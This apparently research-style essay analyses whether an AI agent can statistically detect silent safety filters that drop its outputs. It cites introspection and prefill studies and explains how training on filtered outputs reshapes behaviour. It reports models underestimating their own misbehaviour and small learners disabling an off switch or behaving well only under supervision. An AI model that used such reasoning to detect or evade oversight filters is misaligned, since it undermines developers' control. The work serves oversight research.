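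The update is less informative if blocks are silent. Heckman's model requires the value of w for each missing case, which a truncated record doesn't include. The agent could still notice that the rate of unasked deletion in its visible outputs fell from 1.80% to 1.01%. If nothing else changed, a filter must have been active in at least one period, although the true rate would remain unknown. Detecting the drop would take about 2,700 outputs from each period.

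In practice, something else often changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression and new system prompts among the changes to deployed models. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. At six of the providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. They also describe three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on X. A developer might well release a new filter together with a new model, and comparing the periods before and after would then measure their combined effect.

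Users may also stop giving the agent clean-up tasks if a strict filter interrupts them, which will make its deletions rarer. An agent that learns may adjust to the new filter too. In both cases, the update affects the outcome directly, so it no longer satisfies the exclusion restriction.

Other differences in filtering have similar problems. Google lets developers adjust some filters, but developers who choose strict settings probably have different users from those who choose lenient ones. On Microsoft's cloud service, requests go through unfiltered when the filtering system is down or too slow. This is closer to an experiment, but the filter may be slow mainly at busy times or on long responses. The clearest comparison is a trial in which the developer randomly assigns sessions to the old or new filter. The agent could use the trial to learn about the filter only if it could tell which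 version each session had.

### Combining several filters

An observer that knows the rules of several filters may be able to recover P without any unfiltered outputs. In *Empirical Distributions in Selection Bias Models*, Vardi (1985) showed when and how to combine samples that passed through different known selection rules.

Suppose one deployment of the coding agent blocks unrequested deletions outside the project folder, and another blocks unrequested deletions inside it. After 10,000 tasks in each deployment, the expected records would be as follows.

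| Output | First deployment | Second deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Unasked deletion inside the folder | 100 | 0 |
| Unasked deletion outside the folder | 0 | 100 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 9,800 |

Neither filter affects the odds between the outputs it permits. The first deployment therefore shows that inside deletions and everything else occur in a ratio of 1 to 98, and the second shows the same ratio for outside deletions. The combined ratio is 1 to 1 to 98, so P must be 1%, 1% and 98%. The observer can then calculate that each filter has an α of 1%.

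This works because both filters permit the "everything else" category, which links the two records. *Large sample theory of empirical distributions in biased sampling models* expresses the general condition using a graph. Each filter is a point, and a line joins two filters if some of the model's outputs can pass both. If a path connects every pair of filters, the combined estimate approaches P as the records grow. If the graph splits into separate groups, the observer can estimate the distribution within each group but not how common one group's outputs are compared with another's.

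No combination of records can reveal outputs that every filter blocks. If both deployments also shared a filter that blocked all attempts to send passwords to an outside server, the observer would recover the agent's behaviour with those attempts left out, and would underestimate α for both. This will probably matter in practice, because a provider may apply the same basic filter to every product and let developers add their own.

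Vardi's method also requires knowledge of the rules, which a model will rarely have. It is more useful to a developer, who could use it to estimate, without running the agent unfiltered, how often the agent tries to delete files.

### Running the same task twice

In *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (2019), Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy treat scientific journals as a filter that may favour some results over others, and estimate its selection function, which nobody has written down. One of their methods uses projects that repeat published studies and report the new results whatever they are. Without selective publication, and after allowing for differences in sample size, a strong original result followed by a weak replication should be as common as a weak original followed by a strong replication. If the first pattern is three times as common as the second, journals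 must be three times as likely to publish a strong result as a weak one.

The same comparison would work for the coding agent. Suppose a developer runs each of 10,000 tasks twice, first with the filter and then without it in a safe test environment. If the filter blocks the first output, the pair disappears from the record. If neither run were filtered, the agent would delete only on the first run in about 196 pairs, and only on the second in about 196 others. A filter that blocks half of the deletions reduces the first number to about 98 and leaves the second unchanged. The ratio of the first number to the second shows that a deletion is half as likely to pass the filter as another output.

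Differences between tasks can't distort this ratio, as they could with two separate samples. If some tasks lead to deletion far more often than others, both counts change in the same proportion. But this ratio, like Q/P, identifies the selection function only up to a constant factor.

Andrews and Kasy have another method that doesn't require repeated studies. It assumes that a study's true effect is unrelated to its precision, so without selection, results from small studies should look like those from large studies with more random error added. Any other difference is evidence of selection. The assumption works like an exclusion restriction and can fail for a similar reason, for instance if researchers plan larger studies when they expect smaller effects.

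### Prior knowledge

A model that has read that developers use filters needs no statistics to suspect one. To combine such a belief with evidence, multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Suppose the coding agent knows P and the rule that a filter would follow, and that α would be 1%. Each passed output then multiplies the odds of a filter by 1/0.99. Starting from even odds, the agent would need n outputs to reach odds of 9 to 1, where

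(1/0.99)^n = 9, so n = ln 9 / ln(1/0.99) ≈ 219

An agent whose training reading led it to start with odds of 9 to 1 would therefore be as confident before its first task as an agent without that knowledge would be after 219 passed outputs. For a filter with an α of 0.03%, the same prior would be equivalent to about 7,300 passed outputs.

A single session adds little to such a belief. After 50 passed outputs, an agent that started 90% sure of a filter would be about 94% sure, and one that started 50% sure would be about 62% sure. An assessment based only on the outputs would miss most of what the better-informed agent believed. How much a developer should disclose is a separate design question, but the model may already know what is public.

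General knowledge of filters may not apply to a particular deployment. Google's adjustable filters are off by default for its newer models in one interface, so a model that has read about them could be wrongly confident that they are on. If the agent completes a deletion outside the folder that nobody asked for, it can rule out a filter that always blocks such deletions, but if it strongly believed that some filter exists, it should still believe that.

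An AI can strongly believe that a filter exists without knowing its rule. Documentation that describes what the filter checks is more informative because it shortens the list of plausible rules. If each rule blocks 1% of outputs and the list shrinks from a million rules to 1,000, an observer who knows P would need 986 outputs to test for a filter instead of 1,673.

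## Measuring how well models know their own behaviour

The limit of (1 − α)^n assumes an observer that knows P exactly, while an observer that knows nothing about P can learn nothing about a silent filter from the outputs that pass. Real models fall between these extremes. Some researchers have tested whether models can predict how often they behave in a certain way, because a model needs this knowledge to notice missing outputs. Others have tested whether models recognise text that someone has altered or inserted, which matters when a filter edits outputs instead of dropping them. Models are better at recognising altered text than at predicting their own behaviour, but this helps little against a filter that truncates.

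### How good an estimate the agent would need

With unlimited outputs, the coding agent could learn that its visible rate of unasked deletion is 1.01%. To distinguish this from an unfiltered rate of 2%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, it would also need to estimate its unfiltered rate with a standard error of at most about 0.4 percentage points.

The direction of the error matters too. If the agent believes it deletes files on 1% of tasks, a visible rate of 1.01% looks normal and the agent misses the filter. If it believes the rate is 4%, a visible rate of 2% looks like evidence of a filter even when there is none.

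### Predicting rates of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-prediction on nine public evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure, exploiting flaws in a test, and breaking a policy while using tools. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers asked each model to predict its rate in every condition, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behaviour, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they are unrelated to it.

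The study tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models, running each frontier model with and without reasoning. As a control, it asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

| What the model saw | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

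Direct self-report was almost useless for predicting a model's behaviour. Seeing the exact questions helped, but models predicted their own behaviour no better than that of other models. Other models' predictions about themselves were a better guide to a model's behaviour than its own predictions, with an average correlation of 0.35. The best predictor in the study was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of 0.53.

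Such a result would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to each model to know. This was nearly the case on one evaluation of how often models answer correctly, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. On the evaluations of policy violations by agents, the share was as high as 97%, yet self-report still had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.08. Those evaluations are closest to the coding agent's situation, although a model shown only the start of a long task also has to guess how the rest would go.

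Seeing its own past record didn't give a model an advantage either. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates in other conditions, the correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for a separate model that read the same records. This suggests that notes on past behaviour would help the coding agent about as much as any other reader.

Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models. The estimated difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so frontier models' self-reports could still be modestly more accurate.

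A correlation measures whether a model can tell which situations are riskier. To detect a filter from a single overall rate, a model also has to estimate that rate accurately, and the errors were large. Direct self-reports were on average 19 percentage points too low, and 42 points too low on an evaluation of misuse under pressure. Part of this error comes from a flattering bias. For harmful behaviours, models gave rates 15 points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. These behaviours are often much more common than the agent's deletions, so the error for deletions may be a different size. Its direction is still relevant because developers mostly filter harmful behaviour, and a model that underestimates how often it would misbehave has less reason to think that anything is missing.

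However, an inaccurate self-report doesn't prove ignorance. The researchers varied the models' incentives to answer honestly, but could not fully distinguish a model that doesn't know its rate from one that knows it and misreports it.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour can improve its predictions of that behaviour, but the training also changes the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models and found that a trained model could end up describing how it behaved before the training. The improvement was also mostly limited to questions similar to those used in training.

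Models have done no better at recognising their sampling temperature, a setting that affects all of their outputs by controlling how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), one of Google's Gemini models usually denied having such a setting when asked a simple question about it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) then tested whether models could tell if a text had been generated at a high or low temperature. They did no better than guessing, and no better on their own text than on other models' text. A filter that changes only 1% of responses should be even harder to recognise.

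### A benchmark that points the other way

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Me, Myself, and π*, using a benchmark called Introspect-Bench. Models must complete its four tasks without writing out any reasoning.

- Predict a particular word, between the first and the tenth, of the reply the model would give to a prompt.
- Predict which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning about it.
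- Work out which of five similar questions led to a given reply.
- Write indirect clues to a secret word, so that a fresh copy of the model can guess it.

Each model also tried to predict the others' behaviour. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, with a p-value of 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. On the word task, scores ranged from 38% to 60%.

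Naphade and colleagues ask what a model would do with one prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar ask how often it does something across many. A model can answer the first kind of question without knowing anything about itself, by starting to compute its reply and reporting the result. Another model that uses this method to predict the first model's reply gets its own reply instead, which is usually wrong because the benchmark's designers chose tasks on which models' replies differ. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, mention a similar explanation for an earlier finding that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained on the same data.

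Blandfort and Pawar suggest the same distinction. The computation that produces a reply contains that reply's properties, but no single computation contains the rate of a behaviour across situations. Their training experiment partly supports this, since models that learned to predict their replies to single prompts got better at that task but not at predicting rates.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the conflict, but not all of it. A model that sees the exact test questions could in principle simulate its answer to each and average them, but the correlation was only 0.24. Perhaps models can't do this many times within one answer. The studies also used different models and controls. The most direct test would be to ask the same models both kinds of question about the same items, without extra training, and neither study did this.

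Results from training are also mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters each to judge claims about their own behaviour, then trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. Both models are small, so this is weak evidence about frontier models.

Even if the favourable result is right, it would not help the coding agent much, because predicting a likely reply is different from estimating the probability of a rare one. An agent that always predicted "I would not delete anything without asking" would be right on 98% of tasks but would learn nothing about the other 2%, where the filter acts.

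### Recognising whole texts

The simplest test of recognition is to show a model a text and ask whether the model wrote it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tried this with ten models. Because about one text in ten was a model's own, answering "no" every time would have scored 90%, and most models scored below that. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance.

Models recognise their own text better when they can compare it with another text. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), the best models picked their own text out of a pair about 80% of the time or more on every dataset. When given single texts, most were close to 50%. A deployed agent reading its history normally has no second text to compare, so it faces the harder task.

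### Signals inside the model

A model can also react to unfamiliar text without being asked about it. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to a token, so an unexpected token has high surprisal. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is the average surprisal of the next token under the model's own probabilities, and it is low when the model is confident about that token.

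Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that entropy was three to four times lower when models continued their own text than when they continued other text. The type of text could explain some of this difference, so they also had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token for models of about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent at about 2 billion. It was also absent in a model that had not yet had the later training that turns it into an assistant.

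Part of the cause seems to be a running measure of surprise. Adding a token that was more surprising than expected raised the entropy of the next prediction roughly in proportion. Shifting the model's internal states in the direction associated with surprise had the same effect.

The model's explicit reports apparently relied on comparing the answer with what it had planned to say when it read the question. The researchers wrote the start of some of the model's answers, a technique known as prefilling, and asked whether the start was its own. On five topics, the model gave probabilities of 56% to 99% to the correct verdict, that it was not. They then replaced the stored computations for the user's question with those from a question that matched the inserted text. The probability fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. The part of the replacement that carried information about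 surprise made no difference to the verdict.

An earlier experiment also suggests that models compare their replies with their earlier internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) forced Claude models to reply with a random word, then asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually called it an accident. Lindsey repeated this with 50 sentence-word pairs, adding a representation of the forced word to the model's internal states from before the reply. The models then called the word an accident less often, most clearly in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Adding the representation after the reply had no similar effect. Lindsey calls these abilities "highly unreliable", and they may depend on the artificial setting.

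Success on such tests doesn't show that a model has identified the cause of what it detects. In another of Lindsey's experiments, models had to report whether someone had inserted a concept into their internal states. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open-weight models and added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported an insertion in that condition too. They may have detected something unusual without being able to tell what caused it.

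### How often models detect inserted text

The best figures for current filters that edit come from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026). They collected harmless preferences that each model expressed consistently, such as indie games over blockbusters. They inserted text arguing for the opposite choice in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in an earlier turn.

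When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never raised a false alarm on untouched text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered text, was between 55% and 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers ask. With the strongest method they measured, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of altered reasoning.

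Models also reacted to insertions that they didn't report. Opus 4.5 returned to its original preference in 49% of cases where its reasoning had been altered. Across the three kinds of insertion, it either reported the change or resisted it, but not both, in 32% to 40% of cases. An assessor who only asks the model would miss some of its reactions, although a model can also return to a preference simply because it holds it strongly.

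In a broader test of 14 models on 2,772 items, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. This means it gave an altered turn a higher probability of tampering than an unaltered one 80% of the time. When told only to continue the conversation, models almost never mentioned the alteration, and only the two Opus models ever did.

Several things besides authorship affected the results:

- **Style.** Models were more likely to disown text whose wording didn't match their own.
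- **Success.** Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all coding sessions, including most of its own successful ones.
- **Formatting.** Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, had added hidden tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a clue, and removing them changed the results.

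A high detection rate can mean little without a false-alarm rate. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted transcripts in which an AI had behaved badly, but Wang and colleagues had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 itself behaving that way, so they could not measure how often it would have disowned its own bad behaviour.

### One substituted word

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered replies while models were still writing them. Each time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and let the model continue. The benchmark pairs each of 100 factual questions with 101 replacements (100 words and one phrase), and Cetoli ran all 10,100 combinations on each of 19 open-weight models.

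The average surprisal of the next eight tokens rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54 nats per token compared with an untouched reply. Most replies went wrong, for example by becoming repetitive or returning too often to the odd word. Between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model, included a comment that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% of replies overall included a statement that a word had been substituted. The other comments usually attributed the word to a typing error, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

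The models whose surprisal rose most were not the ones that commented most. Surprisal rose most in gpt-oss-20B, which flagged the odd word in 13% of replies. Qwen2.5-14B flagged it in 46%, though its surprisal rose by only 0.18 nats. Cetoli didn't test frontier models, and three of the tested models also judged the replies, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the study shows that a model can register a change without mentioning it, and that a model that notices a change can easily be wrong about its cause.

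### Why these results do not transfer to truncation

All of these recognition studies tested forms of editing. Their results apply fairly directly to a filter that substitutes text or passes a request to another model, because the model's own turns then contain text it didn't write. They are much less informative about a filter that silently drops outputs.

Edited text can be very improbable under P. Suppose a filter replaces the coding agent's blocked deletions with a command that moves the files to a recovery folder, and without the filter the agent would choose that command only once in 10,000 tasks. With the filter, the command appears in about 1% of tasks, so it is about 100 times as probable with the filter as without it. Under truncation, each passed output is at most 1.01 times as probable with the filter as without it, so even an agent that knew P and the rule would need about 460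 passed outputs to get as much evidence as one substitute command provides.

The model itself produced every output that passes a truncating filter, in the context where that output appears. The output has the model's own style and fits what the model planned to say, so the comparison between plan and answer that Asvin G. and Lindsey describe would show no mismatch.

A filter can even lower average surprisal. If the coding agent classified each of its outputs only as an unasked deletion or something else, a deletion would have a surprisal of 3.9 nats and anything else about 0.02. The average would be about 0.10 nats per task without the filter and about 0.06 with it, because the filter removes some of the surprising outputs. A model that reacts only to unusually surprising text would rate the filtered record as more normal than the unfiltered one.

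A model's next prediction depends on its context, so if the same history arises once with a filter and once without, the model computes the same thing both times, and no internal signal differs between the two cases. A model can detect truncation only because some histories are more common with a filter than without one, and using that difference requires an estimate of P.

The contrast is weaker for limits on single tokens. If a format rule forces the model to begin with a bracket to which it gave a probability of one in a thousand, the bracket has a surprisal of 6.9 nats and stands out much as an inserted word would. The same applies whenever a filter blocks nearly everything the model would otherwise do in a given situation.

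### Deleted reasoning

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a model can detect that a filter has silently removed some of its outputs. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, where they altered the written reasoning that models produce before answering. They tested four open-weight models on three sets of exam questions and changed a random half of the reasoning texts.

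One change deleted the second half of the reasoning. The researchers had warned the models that a change was possible, but on two of the three question sets, most results for detecting this deletion were not significantly better than chance. In early trials without a warning, the models' detection of changes in general stayed at chance.

In another test, the researchers told the models what kind of change they had made and asked them to locate it. On one question set, the models found an inserted irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. They found the gap left by a deleted step only a few percent of the time. The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to other models' reasoning.

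Deleting a step from a piece of reasoning can leave a visible break, for example when a later step refers to the missing one. Truncating a set of outputs by dropping whole ones need not leave such a break, so in this respect it should be even harder to detect. On the other hand, Napa and colleagues removed text at random from one piece of reasoning, while a filter removes the same kind of output repeatedly. A model with a long enough record might notice that pattern even if it could never detect the removal of a single step. The researchers also could not test the leading closed models, because their interfaces don't let users supply the reasoning.

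### An experiment on truncation

A developer could test truncation directly by showing a model histories of its own outputs, filtered in half of the trials. For the coding agent, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Run the agent without a filter in a safe test environment, on a fixed set of tasks, and measure how often each filter under study would block it. With 50,000 outputs and an α of 1%, the standard error is about 0.04 percentage points.
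2. For each trial, draw n tasks and collect one new output for each. In a random half of the trials, apply the filter, and whenever it blocks an output, let the agent try the same task again until an attempt passes.
3. Prepare both kinds of history with the same software, show one to the agent, and ask how probable it is that a filter removed something.
4. Repeat with new histories for different values of α and n.

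Retrying the same task keeps the number and mix of tasks equal, so the agent can't use either as a clue. Identical preparation avoids accidental signs such as the hidden tags in the prefill study. At first, the outputs should come from separate runs, which makes the limit easy to calculate. A later version could use whole sessions, where each output depends on earlier ones.

Unasked deletions make up only 2% of the agent's outputs, so a test with a larger α needs a more common habit. Harmless habits, such as adding comments to code, work well and also make the agent less likely to misreport its behaviour to look better.

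The earlier limit on the sum of the error rates gives a maximum for balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^n / 2

If α varies between tasks, the product of the separate factors replaces (1 − α)^n. The table gives the maximum for a constant α.

| Blocked mass (α) | 10 outputs | 50 outputs | 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.5% | 52.4% | 59.1% |
| 1% | 54.8% | 69.7% | 93.3% |
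| 5% | 70.1% | 96.2% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 94.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures are for an observer that knows P and the rule. At an α of 1%, an agent that didn't know the rule and could only count its deletions would reach at most about 62% with 50 outputs and 72% with 200.

The top row also provides a check on the experiment. With 50 outputs and an α of 0.1%, no observer can score much above 52%. If the agent scores 60% over many trials, the histories must contain some other clue, which the developer should find and remove before trusting the other results.

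About 620 trials are enough to distinguish a balanced accuracy of 55% from guessing, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Each trial needs a new history, since reusing outputs would make the results depend on one another.

False alarms need a separate count, because models differ in how readily they report that something is wrong. An agent that answers "filtered" in 80% of filtered trials has shown no ability to detect the filter if it gives the same answer in 80% of unfiltered ones. Asking the agent for a probability lets the developer set the threshold afterwards, for instance to give 5% false alarms on unfiltered histories. With that threshold and an α of 1%, the detection rate with 50 outputs should be at most 8.3%.

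### Separating self-knowledge from good guessing

Evaluators should also give the same histories to an outside model, with the same description of the agent and its tasks. If the outside model does as well as the agent, the agent's success comes from general knowledge of how AI agents behave or from skill at reading the record. If the agent does clearly better, it probably knows something about its own P that the outside model doesn't. This comparison explains the agent's success, but a high score isn't safe in either case, because the agent can still detect the filter.

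Varying the information that the agent receives would help explain its errors. In one version, it would see only the history. In a second, the developer would also give it the measured rates from the first step, and in a third, the filter's rule as well. If the agent guesses at random in the first version but comes close to the limit in the third, it can draw the right conclusions from a history and is only missing the facts. A developer who relied on its ignorance would then have to consider what else might supply those facts, such as notes from earlier sessions. If the agent fails even in the third version, it may be bad at counting, which the developer could test by letting it run code on the history.

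It would also be useful to include unfiltered histories from a copy of the agent trained to ask first more often, so that it deletes without asking on about 1% of tasks. This follows the logic of the extra condition Singh and colleagues added. If the agent reports a filter just as often for these histories as for filtered ones, it has noticed that deletions are rare but can't tell why. If the two kinds of history match closely, no observer could tell them apart, so a difference in the agent's answers would again point to an accidental clue.

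The developer can then express the result as a share of the possible improvement over guessing. With 50 outputs and an α of 1%, guessing gives 50% and the maximum is 69.7%, so an agent that scored 55% would achieve about a quarter of the improvement possible from the record. This share applies only to the model and the way of asking that were tested, so a developer should try several ways of asking, use the highest score, and repeat the test when the model changes. Changing how the question was asked raised Opus 4.5's detection of edited reasoning to as much as 95%.

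## Checking what training on filtered outputs teaches

Training can adapt an agent to a filter that the agent can't detect from its own history, because training can change a model's behaviour without the model inferring anything. At an α of 1%, a session of 50 tasks contains an average of 0.5 blocked outputs, while a training run on a million outputs contains about 10,000. The optimiser, the program that adjusts the model's weights, makes blocked kinds of output less likely whenever that improves the training score. It can do this without any concept of a filter, even if no single conversation contains any sign of one.

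In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) distinguish a trained policy from the process that produced it. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, a reinforcement learning process adapts to its environment, but the finished policy is usually frozen. A language model is a partial exception because it can respond to what appears in its context, though its weights stay the same.

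An assessor should find out which filters were running when the developer collected the training data, because training on that data can't have adapted the model to a filter added later. The same applies to transcripts from a deployed product if the developer uses them to train a later model.

### A model of modified actions

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, rewards, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Langlois and Everitt added one element to make a Modified-Action Markov Decision Process: P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent ends up carrying out action a in state s when its policy is π. For a constraint that permits only some actions in each state, they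 define it as

P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z(s, π) if the constraint permits a in state s, and 0 if it does not,

where Z(s, π) is the total probability that π gives to the permitted actions. This is the earlier formula for truncation, with π as P and Z as 1 − α. The model also covers modifications that depend on the whole policy, such as a supervisor who inspects a network's internal states before letting it act.

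### Which objectives ignore the filter

Several common learning objectives lead to the same best policy when there is no filter, but Langlois and Everitt proved that they can lead to different ones when something modifies the actions.

Three of the objectives use action values. V(s, a) is the expected total reward for carrying out action a in state s and then continuing (most authors write it as Q, hence "Q-learning"). Each algorithm updates the value towards

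V(s, a) = reward + γ × (value of the next action, a′)

and they differ in which next action they use.

- **Q-learning** uses the action with the highest value, whether or not the filter would permit it.
- **Virtual Sarsa** draws the next action from the policy π, before the filter acts.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that the agent actually carries out, after the filter.

The equations for the first two algorithms don't include P_A, so they learn the policy that would be best with no filter. Suppose the coding agent could finish clean-up tasks quickly by deleting files, but a filter usually stops it. Q-learning would still value starting a clean-up task as if the deletion would go through. Empirical Sarsa would base that value on what usually happens, so it would value clean-up tasks less and the agent might learn to avoid them. But once in a clean-up task, the agent would still try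 to delete files, because Empirical Sarsa ignores the filter when valuing the current action.

Direct reward maximisation tries whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward. It can keep any change that increases reward with the filter in place, including ways of avoiding the filter.

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep carrying out every action in every state. A filter with a fixed rule breaks this condition because the agent never carries out a blocked action, so the action's value stays at the initial guess. A filter that blocks a random half of deletions can satisfy the condition. The proofs also assume a table with a separate value for every state and action, which no language model has. Empirical Sarsa has the further problem that its equations sometimes have no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's example, a supervisor replaces an action only if the agent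 is certain to choose it. The action is the best choice until the agent always chooses it, so the policy never settles.

### What the algorithms learned in 2021

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in small artificial environments, using an evolution strategy for direct reward maximisation.

In the main environment, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

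Another environment has an off switch that the agent can disable before a supervisor interrupts it. In a third, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. The last environment has three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the software tends to select the actions that the policy makes unlikely.

| Environment | Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Empirical Sarsa | Evolution strategy |
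|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated oversight | Choose the real task, try to exploit the flaw, and get aborted | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there | Behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw for real |
| Off switch | Leave it alone | Disables it | Disables it |
| Whisky | Drink it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Inverted choices | Always choose the best action and earn −0.46 on average | Same as Q-learning | Mostly chooses the worst action and earns 0.55 |

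In the first environment, each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The evolution strategy earned the most by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable there, despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see that the reward is flawed. The whisky example shows a drawback of ignoring modifications, since an algorithm that doesn't learn to get around a supervisor may not learn to avoid damaging itself either.

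### What carries over to language models

Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of whole responses according to their rewards. Langlois and Everitt tested an early method of this kind, REINFORCE, only in the environment with inverted choices. It split its choices almost evenly between the two best actions and earned −0.54, less than any other algorithm. They noted that REINFORCE behaves differently from the others and left a precise account to future work. A developer therefore can't assume that a language model will ignore a filter as Q-learning does.

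Kenton and colleagues later criticized the model's diagrams for treating the policy as if it were an ordinary variable. They also showed that incentive diagrams in general can mislead when a mechanism in the environment depends on other mechanisms. This weakens conclusions that rest only on the diagrams, but the proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa don't depend on them.

More recent work measures the effects of training directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. For a filter, the relevant trait is the behaviour it blocks, and the pressure on that behaviour depends on what the developer does with blocked responses.

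### Giving blocked responses zero reward

A policy-gradient method typically compares each response's reward with an average. The difference is called the advantage, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a passed response earns 1 and a blocked one earns 0. With an α of 1%, the average reward is 0.99, so a blocked response has an advantage of −0.99 and a passed one 0.01. Training therefore teaches the agent to avoid being blocked.

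Many methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting distribution, P. With a penalty of weight β, the best new distribution is proportional to

P(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward for output x. If β is 0.1, the odds of a blocked output fall by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. For a filter that blocks only deletions outside the project folder, these deletions would fall from 1% of outputs to about one in two million. Deletions inside the folder earn the same as any other passed output, so they would stay at about 1%.

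The agent loses reward only when the filter blocks a deletion. If the filter always misses one kind of deletion, that kind keeps its full reward, and training can make it more common if it also helps the agent finish tasks.

A reward of 0 penalizes a blocked response only when the average reward is above 0. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent fails 80% of its hardest tasks. The average reward on those tasks is about −0.6, so a blocked response has an advantage of about 0.6, and training would make blocked responses more likely. A developer who wants to discourage them should check the advantage each one receives.

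### Dropping blocked responses and imitating the rest

A developer can also discard the blocked responses and train the model to imitate the rest. The training maximises the average of log p(x) over the passed outputs, where p is the model's current distribution. The passed outputs follow Q, and the average is highest when p equals Q, so enough training moves the model from P to Q.

Training on outputs that pass the filter on deletions outside the folder lowers the agent's rate of unasked deletion from 2% to about 1.01%. The filter caught 50% of unasked deletions before this training, but it now catches none because all the remaining ones are inside the folder.

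If a filter blocks a random half of deletions, some remain after each round of training. The deletion rate is 1.01% after one round, and the filter blocks half of those deletions. Two more rounds lower the rate to about 0.51% and then 0.25%. With the error rates of Claude Code's classifier from the earlier example, the block rate α would fall from 2.05% to 0.69% after one round and 0.45% after two. It would then level off near 0.4%, because the classifier would still block that share of harmless outputs by mistake. The block rate can therefore stay steady while the kinds of outputs being blocked change substantially.

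*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) explains that sampling limits such as top-p also rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep, so training on the text they produce has a similar effect. A model that imitates text sampled with top-p learns to leave out the unlikely tokens. Applying top-p to the new model can then cut some of the tokens that were kept the first time, because the permitted set depends on the new model's probabilities.

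In reinforcement learning, dropping a response often means setting its advantage to zero, which is different from setting its reward to zero. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) gives an example from models that write code, where the training software can ignore responses that reach a length limit by setting their advantage to zero. The more of these responses it ignored, the faster outputs grew and the closer they came to the limit, though ignoring 30% had about the same effect on growth as ignoring all of them. Ignoring them also made the responses less diverse, and when the software ignored all of them, performance rose quickly and then fell. Training was more stable when the software ignored only a set proportion of the responses that reached the limit, and none that were wrong or repetitive.

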